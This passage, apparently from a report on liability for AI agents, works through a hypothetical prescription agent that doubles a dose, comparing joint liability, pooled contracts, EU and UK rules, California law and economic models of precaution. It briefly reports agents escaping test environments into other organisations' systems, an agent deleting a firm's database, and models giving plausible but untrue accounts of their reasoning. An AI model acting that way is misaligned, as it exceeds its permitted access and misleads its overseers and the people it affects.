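Good records could still make the prescription case quick to settle. A log would show that the database returned 50 milligrams and that the agent then ordered 50-milligram tablets twice a day. Comparing these entries with the database manual would reveal the mismatch. The log would not show why the model misread the figure, and asking the model would not help much, because its account of its own reasoning can be plausible but untrue, as Reed and colleagues warn.

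If the records cut the cost of proving each claim from $30,000 to $5,000, the patient would gain by suing all five firms. She would keep $175,000, compared with $195,000 if a single party answered for everything. The difference between the two rules would shrink from $100,000 to $20,000, provided all five firms could pay.

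## The case for shared responsibility

Reed and colleagues observe that no single organisation controls an entire AI supply chain. Supporters of shared responsibility see this as a reason to hold the firms responsible together. They may mean joint and several liability, which the law imposes after an injury, or a pooled contract that the firms sign before anything goes wrong, as in integrated project delivery.

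Joint liability and pooled contracts do different jobs, though people often confuse them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives liability two aims: compensating people whom an agent harms and making the firms behind it more careful. Joint liability mainly serves compensation, and it applies even to firms that never agreed to it. Pooled contracts, which bind only the firms that sign them, are meant to make those firms help each other avoid mistakes.

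### The whole bill from any firm at fault

The patient broke one hip, and nobody can say which part of the fracture the database company caused. If the database had reported doses per tablet, or if the integrator had tested the agent, she would not have fallen. Each mistake was a cause of the whole injury. The court's percentages measure blame, so the firms have good reason to use them to divide the bill among themselves, but they are a poor reason to make the patient collect five separate shares. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that joint and several liability applies where several parties' choices produce a harm that nobody can cleanly separate. Hilbert adds that shares are hard to prove when different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it.

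The rule also saves the patient money. She has to win against only one firm, so if each case costs $30,000 she keeps $170,000, as much as if the integrator were liable for everything. She can also choose which firm to sue, which matters if the integrator has gone bankrupt.

Suppose she sues the clinic. It pays her $200,000 although it was only 10% to blame, and then seeks $180,000 from the other four. If the fine-tuner is bankrupt and can't pay its $40,000, American law usually spreads that share over the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The clinic would end up paying $25,000 instead of $20,000, provided the others paid their part. The patient already has her money, though the firms, which have the logs and manuals, may still argue for years about who did what.

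Some American states apply joint liability only to a defendant with more than half of the blame. In the prescription case even the integrator has only 40%, so the patient would again have to collect each firm's share separately. A longer supply chain makes it less likely that any firm will have more than half.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a less obvious reason for joint liability: people sometimes blame the AI itself, which cannot pay anyone. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. About a third put some of the blame on the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of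 the deployer. Some of this shift is expected, because everyone's share grows when one party drops out, but after allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift in 26 of 95 judgments.

They propose a narrow exception that would apply joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the user's share of the damages from the deployer, but she could not recover any share she lost because jurors had shifted blame onto her. The participants read short descriptions online and had only one deployer and one user to choose between, so the experiment is weak evidence about a case with five firms.

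One worry is that jurors who understand such a rule will find a rich company slightly at fault just to get the victim paid, but this rarely happened. Among 258 judgments made after participants learned about joint liability or another rule with a sharp threshold, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

### Profits in one pool

Pooled contracts for large projects began in North Sea oil exploration, where nobody knew what a project would cost or whether it was technically possible. *Negotiating an Integrated Project Delivery Agreement* (Ashcraft, 2010), a construction lawyer's guide, traces integrated project delivery to those contracts.

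The trades whose work most affects the others, usually including the mechanical, electrical and plumbing firms, either join the owner, architect and contractor in the main agreement or accept the same terms in their subcontracts. The parties agree on a target cost while the design can still change, then design the building to fit it. In the Rocky Mountain Institute's *Integrated Project Delivery Agreement* (2017), for example, the parties set the final target cost in a later amendment. Under AIA's *Standard Form Multi-Party Agreement for Integrated Project Delivery* (2009), the contract ends if the parties cannot agree on a target.

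In the basic version that Ashcraft describes, the owner promises to pay the firms' direct costs, whatever they turn out to be. The firms put their profit, or part of it, into a pool. Every dollar spent above the target cost takes a dollar out of the pool until it is empty, and after that the owner alone pays the extra costs. If the project costs less than the target, the firms receive their profit and a share of the savings.

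Because each firm's profit depends on the others' work, the firms run the project jointly. Under the AIA form, representatives of all parties must decide unanimously. If they cannot agree, the owner can issue a directive, which the others must follow but may dispute. When costs threaten to exceed the target, the parties must agree on a recovery plan without considering whose fault the problem is.

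The parties' waivers of claims against each other are broad, but the AIA form has exceptions, including wilful misconduct, express warranties and losses that the required insurance covers. ConsensusDocs' *Standard Multi-Party Integrated Project Delivery (IPD) Agreement* (2007), which a group of industry organisations drew up, generally limits each pool member's liability to the other members and the owner to its share of the pool and the savings. Ashcraft's main argument for such limits is that people who fear a lawsuit withhold information. Each firm also adds a safety margin to its price, and together the margins exceed what the project needs.

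### Who loses on a $4 million overrun

Suppose the target cost of a hospital wing is $100 million, which covers direct costs only. The profit pool is another $10 million, of which the contractor stands to earn $5 million, the trades $3 million and the architect $2 million. The owner therefore expects to pay $110 million. The work costs $104 million because some ducts do not fit and the trades have to reinstall them.

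Under the pooled contract, the profit falls to $6 million and each firm loses 40% of its expected profit. The owner still pays $110 million. The table compares this with a traditional project, where the architect has a separate contract and the contractor has promised to build for a fixed price.

| | Pooled contract | Fixed price, contractor's mistake | Fixed price, mistake in the drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
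| Owner pays | $110 million | $110 million | $114 million |
| Contractor's profit | $3 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Trades' profit | $1.8 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Architect's profit | $1.2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The fixed-price results depend on who made the mistake, because under the Spearin doctrine the owner pays for errors in the drawings unless it can prove the architect was careless. With $4 million at stake, the parties have good reason to fight about the cause. Under the pooled contract the cause does not change anyone's share, and an architect who notices the contractor about to make a mistake has $800,000 to lose by keeping quiet.

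If the project instead ran $15 million over because of the contractor, a fixed-price contract would leave the contractor without its $5 million profit and another $10 million of its own money. Under the pooled contract, the firms would lose their $10 million profit and the owner would pay the remaining $5 million. Ashcraft thinks firms can put profit equal to about 4% of the cost at risk on many projects. The $4 million overrun would have used up a pool of that size.

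The standard forms vary on these points. ConsensusDocs normally includes profit in the target cost, and uses insurance payments and a contingency fund before the pool. The AIA form rewards savings but has no pool to absorb overruns. The owner keeps paying costs above the target, although the parties can agree that it will stop paying for labour.

### A pool for the prescription agent

A similar contract among the model developer, the database company and the integrator could use the yearly cost of injuries in place of the target cost. The integrator with 400 clinics expected ten injuries a year, costing $2 million. The three firms could make that their target and put $1 million of profit into a pool, half of it from the integrator and a quarter from each of the others. In a year with 13 injuries costing $2.6 million, the integrator would lose $300,000 and the other two $150,000 each, whichever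 firm's part had failed.

But 13 injuries instead of ten could easily be bad luck. Wrong orders are more common than injuries, so counting them would give a steadier measure. Doctors could estimate how many there are by checking a sample of renewals, as they do in Utah.

The firms would also need a joint group with a say over changes to the model or the database. ConsensusDocs requires a risk workshop early in a building project, followed by a register that assigns each main risk to a named member. At a workshop on the prescription agent, somebody might have asked whether the database reported doses per day or per tablet. The firms would have to keep sharing information after the launch. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, recommends that developers tell deployers about a system's intended uses, and that deployers report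 back on changes and actual effects.

Waivers could make such exchanges easier. A firm could more safely show its partners what its monitoring had found if they had given up their right to sue, though the patient's lawyers might still obtain the records.

When the pool is empty, a building's owner pays the extra cost. An injured patient cannot take that role and a small clinic would be unwise to accept it, so the building contract is no guide here. The AI firms would need insurance for losses above the pool.

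Utah's agreement with Doctronic provides for sharing information but not losses, because Doctronic indemnifies the state and the agreement creates no pool between Doctronic and its suppliers. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to negotiate how they share risk, and cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, as a product that involves both. Companies can share risk by contract without pooling profits, for example by having one indemnify the other.

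Hilbert looks to other industries for examples of pooling. American nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance fund. A tax on every vaccine dose pays for vaccine injuries, and legal presumptions help claimants show the cause. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on automated prescriptions would let patients claim compensation without identifying any firm's mistake. Hilbert sees such funds as an addition to fault-based lawsuits.

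### The cost to small and careful firms

Joint liability can seem harsh to a firm that did little wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a victim loses $100,000 and is 1% to blame, a wealthy defendant is also 1% to blame, and a second defendant is 98% to blame. The victim can collect $99,000 from the wealthy defendant. A small database company might well refuse to supply medical agents if a badly placed sentence in its manual could leave it paying for a bankrupt integrator's carelessness.

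The usual reply is that a firm owes nothing unless it was at fault, and can recover the others' shares if they have money. This is only partly reassuring, because even a careful firm has to pay lawyers and cannot be sure the court will agree that it was careful. Exempting firms with small shares would protect them, but the patient would then bear whatever the other firms could not pay. Hilbert points to Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up polluted sites, as a possible compromise. Under it, each contributor is liable for its share unless it can prove that it should pay less.

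Pooled contracts are easier on small firms because these firms can refuse to join the pool. Under ConsensusDocs, a trade that declines to put its profit at risk can work for its costs plus a fee, up to a guaranteed maximum, although the project's managers may replace it.

### People outside the agreement

A waiver between the developer and the integrator does not help the patient, and the AIA form expressly gives outsiders no right to sue under the contract. The patient keeps her ordinary legal claims, though, and the two kinds of sharing can work together. Joint liability would let her collect from any signatory at fault, and the pool would determine which of them finally paid.

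The standard building contracts do not go this far. Under both the AIA and ConsensusDocs forms, each party reimburses the others for bodily injuries to the extent that its own negligence caused them, so if a falling brick hits a visitor, the firms must still argue about fault. Both forms ask the parties to cooperate in defending outsiders' claims, but Ashcraft calls the handling of such claims "unsettled", because a joint defence is difficult when the firms may owe each other money over the same accident. Some contracts also share only the risk of delays and extra costs, and leave a leaking roof to ordinary claims for breach of warranty or professional negligence. A pool that paid for patients' injuries would go further than the building contracts it was modelled on.

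### One developer, thousands of integrators

A large model developer cannot join a management committee for every product that uses its model. Even in construction, integrated project delivery suits large projects with capable owners. El Asmar and Hanna (2012), in *Comparative Analysis of Integrated Project Delivery (IPD) Cost and Quality Performance*, note that owners have used it mostly for complex buildings such as hospitals and laboratories, which justify the heavy upfront work. Their comparison of 35 projects found that it produced better building quality, but an earlier study had found no significant advantage.

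A pool doesn't have to include every supplier. Ashcraft recommends including the firms that must work closely together, as long as they account for at least half of the construction cost, and leaving the others on ordinary contracts. Similarly, an integrator, a fine-tuner and a database company could form a pool and buy the model as a standard part. This would leave out the model developer, which probably has the most money and whose next update might break the agent.

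A developer could instead offer one standard agreement to all its medical integrators, with a few elected representatives on the committee. A levy would need no committee, but it would lose the joint planning that might have exposed the database problem before anyone was hurt. Either arrangement would have to last longer than a building contract, because an agent keeps changing after its launch and some injuries take time to appear. Under ConsensusDocs, members may have to return profits they have already received if costs rise later. AI firms could settle their pool once a year on similar terms.

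## What the law of 2026 says about AI agents

The laws that apply to AI agents at the end of 2026 mix the three positions, partly because they serve different purposes. The EU's AI Act sets out what firms must do to prevent harm and lets regulators fine them. The EU's product liability rules determine who compensates an injured person. Britain relies mostly on consumer and negligence law that predates AI agents, and in the United States the rules vary by state.

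### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives each firm duties according to its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. In the prescription case, the integrator is the provider. The clinic is the deployer because it uses the system in its work.

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and in decisions about jobs, credit and schooling. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, document it, test it and put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. The integrator would answer to regulators for the agent as a whole, and the clinic would answer for stopping the doctors' checks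 if the instructions required them.

A downstream firm can become the provider without building anything. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic that offered the agent to patients under its own brand would fall under the first, although it could agree with the integrator that the integrator would keep the provider's duties. A clinic that connected a general office assistant to its pharmacy orders would probably fall under the third.

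The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put this prohibition in its terms of service, and a clinic that ignored it would have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needed to carry them out.

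Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This would give the integrator a legal reason to ask the database company how it reports doses. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

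*Law at the Speed of AI* warned that a developer could shed responsibility by having its customers register as owners of the finished product. Article 25 partly allows this, because it moves the provider's role from one firm to another instead of making them share it. The developer of a general-purpose model keeps separate duties for the model, such as documenting it for the firms that build on it.

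### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act does not settle who must comply after one firm modifies another's general-purpose model. The Commission addressed this question in guidelines in July 2025. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, the modifying firm becomes the provider of the new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most powerful models).

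Under the guidelines' rough test, a firm that fine-tunes a model takes on duties if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Those duties cover only its modification. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Further training on pharmacy records might take 10²¹ operations, roughly one 3,300th of the threshold.

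The fine-tuner in the prescription case would almost certainly stay below the threshold. It taught the model to read every figure as a dose per tablet, but it would not be the provider of the model or of the finished agent. The regulator could reach it only indirectly, through its written agreement with the integrator.

### Duties that the EU has postponed

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems it lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need approval under EU safety laws. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A prescription agent would probably be in the second group, as a medical device. If so, until August 2028 the Act does not require the integrator to test the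 agent or the clinic to oversee it, nor does it require the supplier agreements in Article 25. Medical device law and ordinary medical rules still apply.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to an October article in The Next Web. If they are right, a developer's duties under the Act may not cover what its agents do to outsiders before release.

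### Software as a product

The AI Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. She would seek it under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. Liability under the new directive is strict, but she still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

The directive counts software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

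Information does not count as a product under the directive. If a doctor had copied a wrong dose from an e-book, the patient would have no claim under the directive against its publisher. The drug database is harder to classify. A digital service is a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer has agreed to the connection. One of the directive's examples is live traffic data in a navigation system, which resembles a feed of current prescriptions. The database company could still argue that its daily totals were only information, and no court has yet decided this under the new rules.

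### Who pays, and for which losses

The directive combines integrated responsibility with joint liability. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for any defective component that it chose to integrate. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. The injured person may claim the whole loss from either. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

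A version of the control test remains as a defence. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The database company could use this defence if a court classed its service as a component, since its figures were correct and the integrator had misused them.

Bertolini wanted legislation to guarantee the integrator's right to recover from its suppliers. The directive recognises the right but leaves the details to national law. It also lets an integrator waive the right against a small software company, though the patient can still claim against that company.

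The kinds of loss that the directive covers are limited to those that private individuals suffer:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not on their own give rise to a claim under the directive. PocketOS, the car-rental software firm whose database an agent deleted, could not claim under it because it is a company and used the data for work. A passenger who overpaid for a flight on a chatbot's advice could not claim under it either. Both would need another basis for a claim, such as contract or negligence.

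### From 9 December 2026

The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An agent that an integrator first sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. If the manufacturer later makes a substantial modification, including through an update or the system's own continuous learning, the modified agent counts as a new product from that moment. Since AI agents change often, many older ones may come under the new rules this way, but a routine update would not be enough.

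Several countries will probably be late. By June, about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's justice ministry published its draft on 23 October and ended its consultation on 12 November, but the government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament when the law firm Wolf Theiss compiled its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

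The delay matters because one private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until a national law puts it into effect. In a country that is late, the patient would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

### The patient's claim in Europe

Suppose the integrator first sells the agent in January 2027, in a member state that has passed its law. The patient would sue the integrator. She could show the court the label from her old bottle and the order for tablets twice as strong. A prescription-renewal agent that doubles a dose falls well short of the safety people are entitled to expect.

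If the integrator disputed this, the court could order it to disclose its logs, and would presume a defect if it refused. Once she had established the defect, the court would probably presume that it caused her fall, because fainting is a typical result of too much blood-pressure medicine. If the technical evidence were still too difficult for her, she would only need to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works.

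The directive also requires a court to presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Such rules include legal duties to keep logs. The AI Act's rules on logs could help her use this presumption, but they will probably not apply to a prescription agent until August 2028.

The integrator might blame the clinic for dropping the doctors' checks. That would not reduce what the integrator owes her, although it might recover some of the money from the clinic under national law. It could also argue that she should have noticed the different strength printed on the new bottle, and the court could reduce her compensation if it found her careless. The directive forbids contracts that limit the integrator's liability to injured people, so terms of service that cap damages, like Doctronic's, would have no effect on this claim.

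She would recover her medical bills and lost wages in full from one defendant, even if the fine-tuner had gone bankrupt. Compensation for pain would depend on national law. She could not sue the clinic under the directive because it only used the agent, so she would have to sue it under the country's ordinary rules on medical negligence. If the clinic had built the agent for its own use, it would count as the manufacturer.

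### Britain and the business that uses the agent

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where regulators have concentrated on the firm that deals with the customer. In March the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, issued guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that buys an agent must check that the supplier has trained the agent to comply with consumer law. Businesses that break the law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

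The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom, the communications regulator, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. In November they sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such products to market.

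On 24 November Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. The same day, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law applies to Muse as it does to any other product. Meta both supplies Muse and deals with the consumer, so it is responsible for Muse under the same approach that makes a shop responsible for a chatbot it buys from another company.

These rules concern how businesses treat consumers, and an injured person would usually sue for negligence or under older product liability law. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, published a draft on AI harms. Under the draft, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so a claimant must find a person or company to hold responsible. The draft then applies the ordinary principles of English private law,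 including negligence. This approach comes closest to fragmented responsibility, since in negligence cases courts judge each defendant by what it should have done.

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian case about bereavement fares, is an early example of the same reasoning. The airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one page against another. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but the argument would be useful to a patient whose clinic relied on a warning in a manual.

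### The patient's claim in California

California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, which would include the developer, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the clinic. None of them may argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their part did not cause it, or that someone else was more at fault.

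How much the patient could collect depends on the type of claim. Under Proposition 51, a ballot measure that California voters approved in 1986, defendants in a negligence case are jointly and severally liable for financial losses such as medical bills and lost wages, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

Suppose the shares of blame are the same as before, but a jury awards the patient $300,000 for pain on top of her $200,000 in bills and wages. She could collect the entire $200,000 from the integrator, but only $120,000 of the award for pain, because it was 40% to blame. The database company would owe her $60,000 for pain, and the developer and the clinic $30,000 each. If the fine-tuner is bankrupt, she loses the $60,000 it owes her.

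If each case still costs her $30,000 to prove, suing the developer or the clinic would gain her nothing. She would sue the integrator and the database company, collect $380,000 and keep $320,000.

She would do better under strict product liability. In *Vandermark v Ford Motor Company* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that the maker of a finished car could not escape liability by tracing the defect to another firm's component. California's courts have also held that Proposition 51 does not divide damages for pain among the firms that supplied a single defective product. The integrator would owe her everything except perhaps the clinic's $30,000, because the clinic used the product and did not sell it. She would collect $470,000 with one lawsuit and keep $440,000.

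She would first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product. No California statute settles this as clearly as the European directive does. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms. The judges suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be a product. This resembles the European distinction between software and information, and the database company would again have the best chance of being treated as a supplier of information.

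### The federal proposal

Congress has not passed a law on these questions. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would not override stronger state laws. The Act might give the patient a claim against the model developer, which owes her only $30,000 for pain under Proposition 51. The final wording would determine whether passing on a doubled dose counts as an unintended action.

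| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who answers | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Integrator for the agent, deployer for its use | Integrated for the product, split for its use |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Developer for its model | Fragmented |
| EU Product Liability Directive | For products first sold after 9 December 2026; some national laws late | Integrator for the whole, jointly with makers of defective components | Integrated and joint |
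| CMA guidance | In force | Business that deals with the consumer | Integrated, usually on the deployer |
| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft | Not binding | Whoever is liable under ordinary private law | Fragmented |
| *Moffatt v Air Canada* | Decided in 2024; not binding on other courts | Deployer | Integrated, on the deployer |
| California negligence law with AB 316 | In force | Every firm at fault | Joint for financial losses, fragmented for pain |
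| California strict product liability | In force, but unsettled for software | Integrator and its suppliers | Integrated and joint |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer for its model's unintended actions | Depends on the final text |

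## Whose precautions each rule rewards

The rules in Europe, Britain and California decide who pays after an agent injures someone. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the injury, so the rule affects how many injuries happen. Economists compare rules by adding what firms spend on precautions to the harm that still happens. The best rule makes this total as small as possible, whoever pays.

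### One firm that might cause harm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a single firm that spends x on care. Each extra euro reduces the probability of an accident, p(x), by less than the one before. If an accident does harm h, the total cost is x + p(x)h. This is lowest when one more euro of care would reduce the expected harm, p(x)h, by exactly one euro.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the two basic rules. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any accident it causes. It therefore bears the cost of both precautions and accidents, and has an incentive to minimise the total. Under the negligence or fault rule, it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the courts. If the courts choose the right standard, the firm will meet it, because doing so frees it from liability.

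Both results assume that one firm controls the risk and can pay for the harm. With AI agents, often no single firm controls the risk, and small integrators may be unable to pay for the harm.

### Three firms and one accident

In an invented case, an agent has a 5% chance of causing €1,000,000 of harm. Three firms can each take one precaution.

| Firm | Cost of its precaution | Cut in the probability | Expected harm avoided |
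|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | €8,000 | 2 points | €20,000 |
| Integrator | €5,000 | 2 points | €20,000 |
| Tool provider | €3,000 | 0.5 points | €5,000 |

If nobody takes any precautions, the expected harm is €50,000. Each precaution avoids more harm than it costs, so all three are worth taking. Together they cost €16,000 and leave a 0.5% chance of an accident, which is €5,000 of expected harm. The total is €21,000.

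Suppose the integrator alone is liable and has no agreement with its suppliers about safety. It spends €5,000 to avoid €20,000 in expected damages. The other two will pay nothing if there is an accident, so, reputation aside, they have no reason to spend anything to prevent one. The chance of an accident stays at 3% and the total is €35,000.

### Splitting the loss

If each firm pays a third of any damages, all three have something to lose, but only the integrator takes its precaution, spending €5,000 to save itself about €6,700. The developer would have to spend €8,000 to save about €6,700, and the tool provider €3,000 to save about €1,700, so neither acts. The total is again €35,000. The result is the same if the integrator pays half and the others a quarter each, as in the earlier prescription example.

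Unequal shares can do better. The developer will act if it bears at least 40% of the loss, the integrator at least 25% and the tool provider at least 60%. These shares add up to 125%, so no division of the loss can make all three act. The best choice is to leave out the tool provider and split the loss between the other two, say 60% to the developer and 40% to the integrator, which brings the total down to €23,000. Whoever sets the shares has to know roughly what each precaution costs and achieves.

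The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). The members of a team cannot see how hard the others work, and they divide everything the team earns. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), explain the proof. If everyone is working as hard as they should, a small shortcut saves a member about as much as it costs the team, say €1,000. To discourage the shortcut, that member's pay has to fall by at least €1,000 when the team's earnings fall by €1,000. But nobody knows who took it, so everyone's pay has to fall by that much. In a team of three, pay would have to fall by at least €3,000 in total, but the team has only €1,000 less to divide. However the team divides its earnings, someone will therefore gain from a shortcut.

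Holmström's remedy is to stop making the shares add up to the whole. Each member could get a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it misses, so that some of the earnings go undistributed. In the accident case, each of the three firms would pay the full €1,000,000, with one payment going to the victim and the other two to the state. All three would then take precautions, provided they could afford the payments. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that this remedy does not generally work when team members dislike risk, as the owners of small firms often do.

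Holmström's result depends on nobody being able to see the others' work. Firms in a pooled building contract manage the job together through a committee, so an architect may notice when a contractor cuts corners. The committee may therefore do more for safety than the pool's formula for sharing losses.

### Buying precautions from suppliers

An integrator that is liable for everything can pay its suppliers to be careful. Paying the developer €8,000 takes €20,000 off the integrator's expected damages, and paying the tool provider €3,000 takes off another €5,000. All three precautions are taken and the total returns to €21,000, even though the law puts no duty on the suppliers.

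For this to work, the integrator must be able to check that it got the testing it paid for. A developer that accepts €8,000 for extra testing and skips the testing is €8,000 better off. There would probably be no accident, and an accident would not prove that the developer had cheated, because accidents can happen even when everyone is careful. An integrator that expects the developer to skip the testing will not pay, and the total goes back to €35,000.

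Promises to cover losses do not remove the need to check. If the developer agreed to reimburse 40% of any damages and the tool provider 60%, both would be careful, but the integrator would bear none of the loss and would skip its own precaution. The total would be €36,000, slightly worse than with no agreement.

The economic case for a single responsible integrator therefore depends mainly on whether the integrator can observe how careful its suppliers are. If it can, its contracts will pass the incentive to take care on to them. If it can't, the incentive stops with the integrator, although the victim still has one firm to sue. Deng and colleagues found that firms often have little insight into the models they build on, which suggests that observing suppliers' care is difficult for integrators of AI agents.

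### An integrator with €200,000

Suppose the integrator is a start-up with assets of €200,000, which is the most it can lose however much harm its agent does. Its precaution costs €5,000 and lowers the chance of that loss by two percentage points, which is worth €4,000 to the firm, so the firm doesn't take it. It buys no precautions from its suppliers either. The total is €50,000, of which an average of €40,000 is harm to victims that goes uncompensated.

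Shavell calls such a firm "judgment proof" and shows that, under strict liability, a firm with few enough assets takes no care. Above that level, care rises with assets. In this example, the integrator would need about €250,000 in assets before its precaution was worth buying. The integrator may also sell agents that should not be on the market. It expects to pay only €10,000 in damages, so it would launch an agent that earned it €15,000 and was expected to cause €50,000 of harm.

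Insurance would solve the problem if the integrator bought it, but the integrator has little reason to. Even if it took its precaution, full cover would cost at least €30,000 and replace its own expected loss of €10,000. Most of the premium would cover harm that the integrator would not otherwise have to compensate.

The law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. An insurer that could see whether the integrator took the precaution would charge about €30,000 if it did and €50,000 if it did not, so the integrator would spend €5,000 on the precaution to save €20,000. If the insurer had to charge the same either way, the integrator would skip the precaution and keep its €5,000. Victims would be sure of compensation,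 but accidents would be no less frequent. Insurers would then have the same difficulty with the integrator that the integrator has with its suppliers.

### A fault rule and an accurate court

Now suppose the court can tell exactly what each firm should have done and whether it did so. If the developer skips its precaution while the others take theirs, there is a 2.5% chance of an accident for which it alone must pay. It would save €8,000 but face €25,000 in expected damages. In the same position, the integrator would save €5,000 but face €25,000, and the tool provider would save €3,000 but face €10,000. All three therefore take their precautions, and the total is €21,000.

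Holmström's problem disappears because the court can observe each firm's effort, even if only afterwards. A firm that took care pays nothing, so taking care saves it far more than a share of the harm avoided.

The victim does worse, though, because when everyone has been careful, nobody is at fault and she bears the remaining losses herself. The firms also ignore these losses when they decide whether to sell the agent. If it earned them €18,000 in total, they would spend €16,000 on precautions and launch it, although its full cost, including the victim's losses, is €21,000.

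Shavell finds that the fault rule also works better when defendants are poor, because taking care removes the risk of liability instead of just reducing it. The improvement in the example is modest. The integrator would take its precaution once it had more than €200,000, compared with about €250,000 under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that the fault rule can produce less care than strict liability when care costs money, as it does here, instead of effort. The fault rule still does better in this example, but it may not in others.

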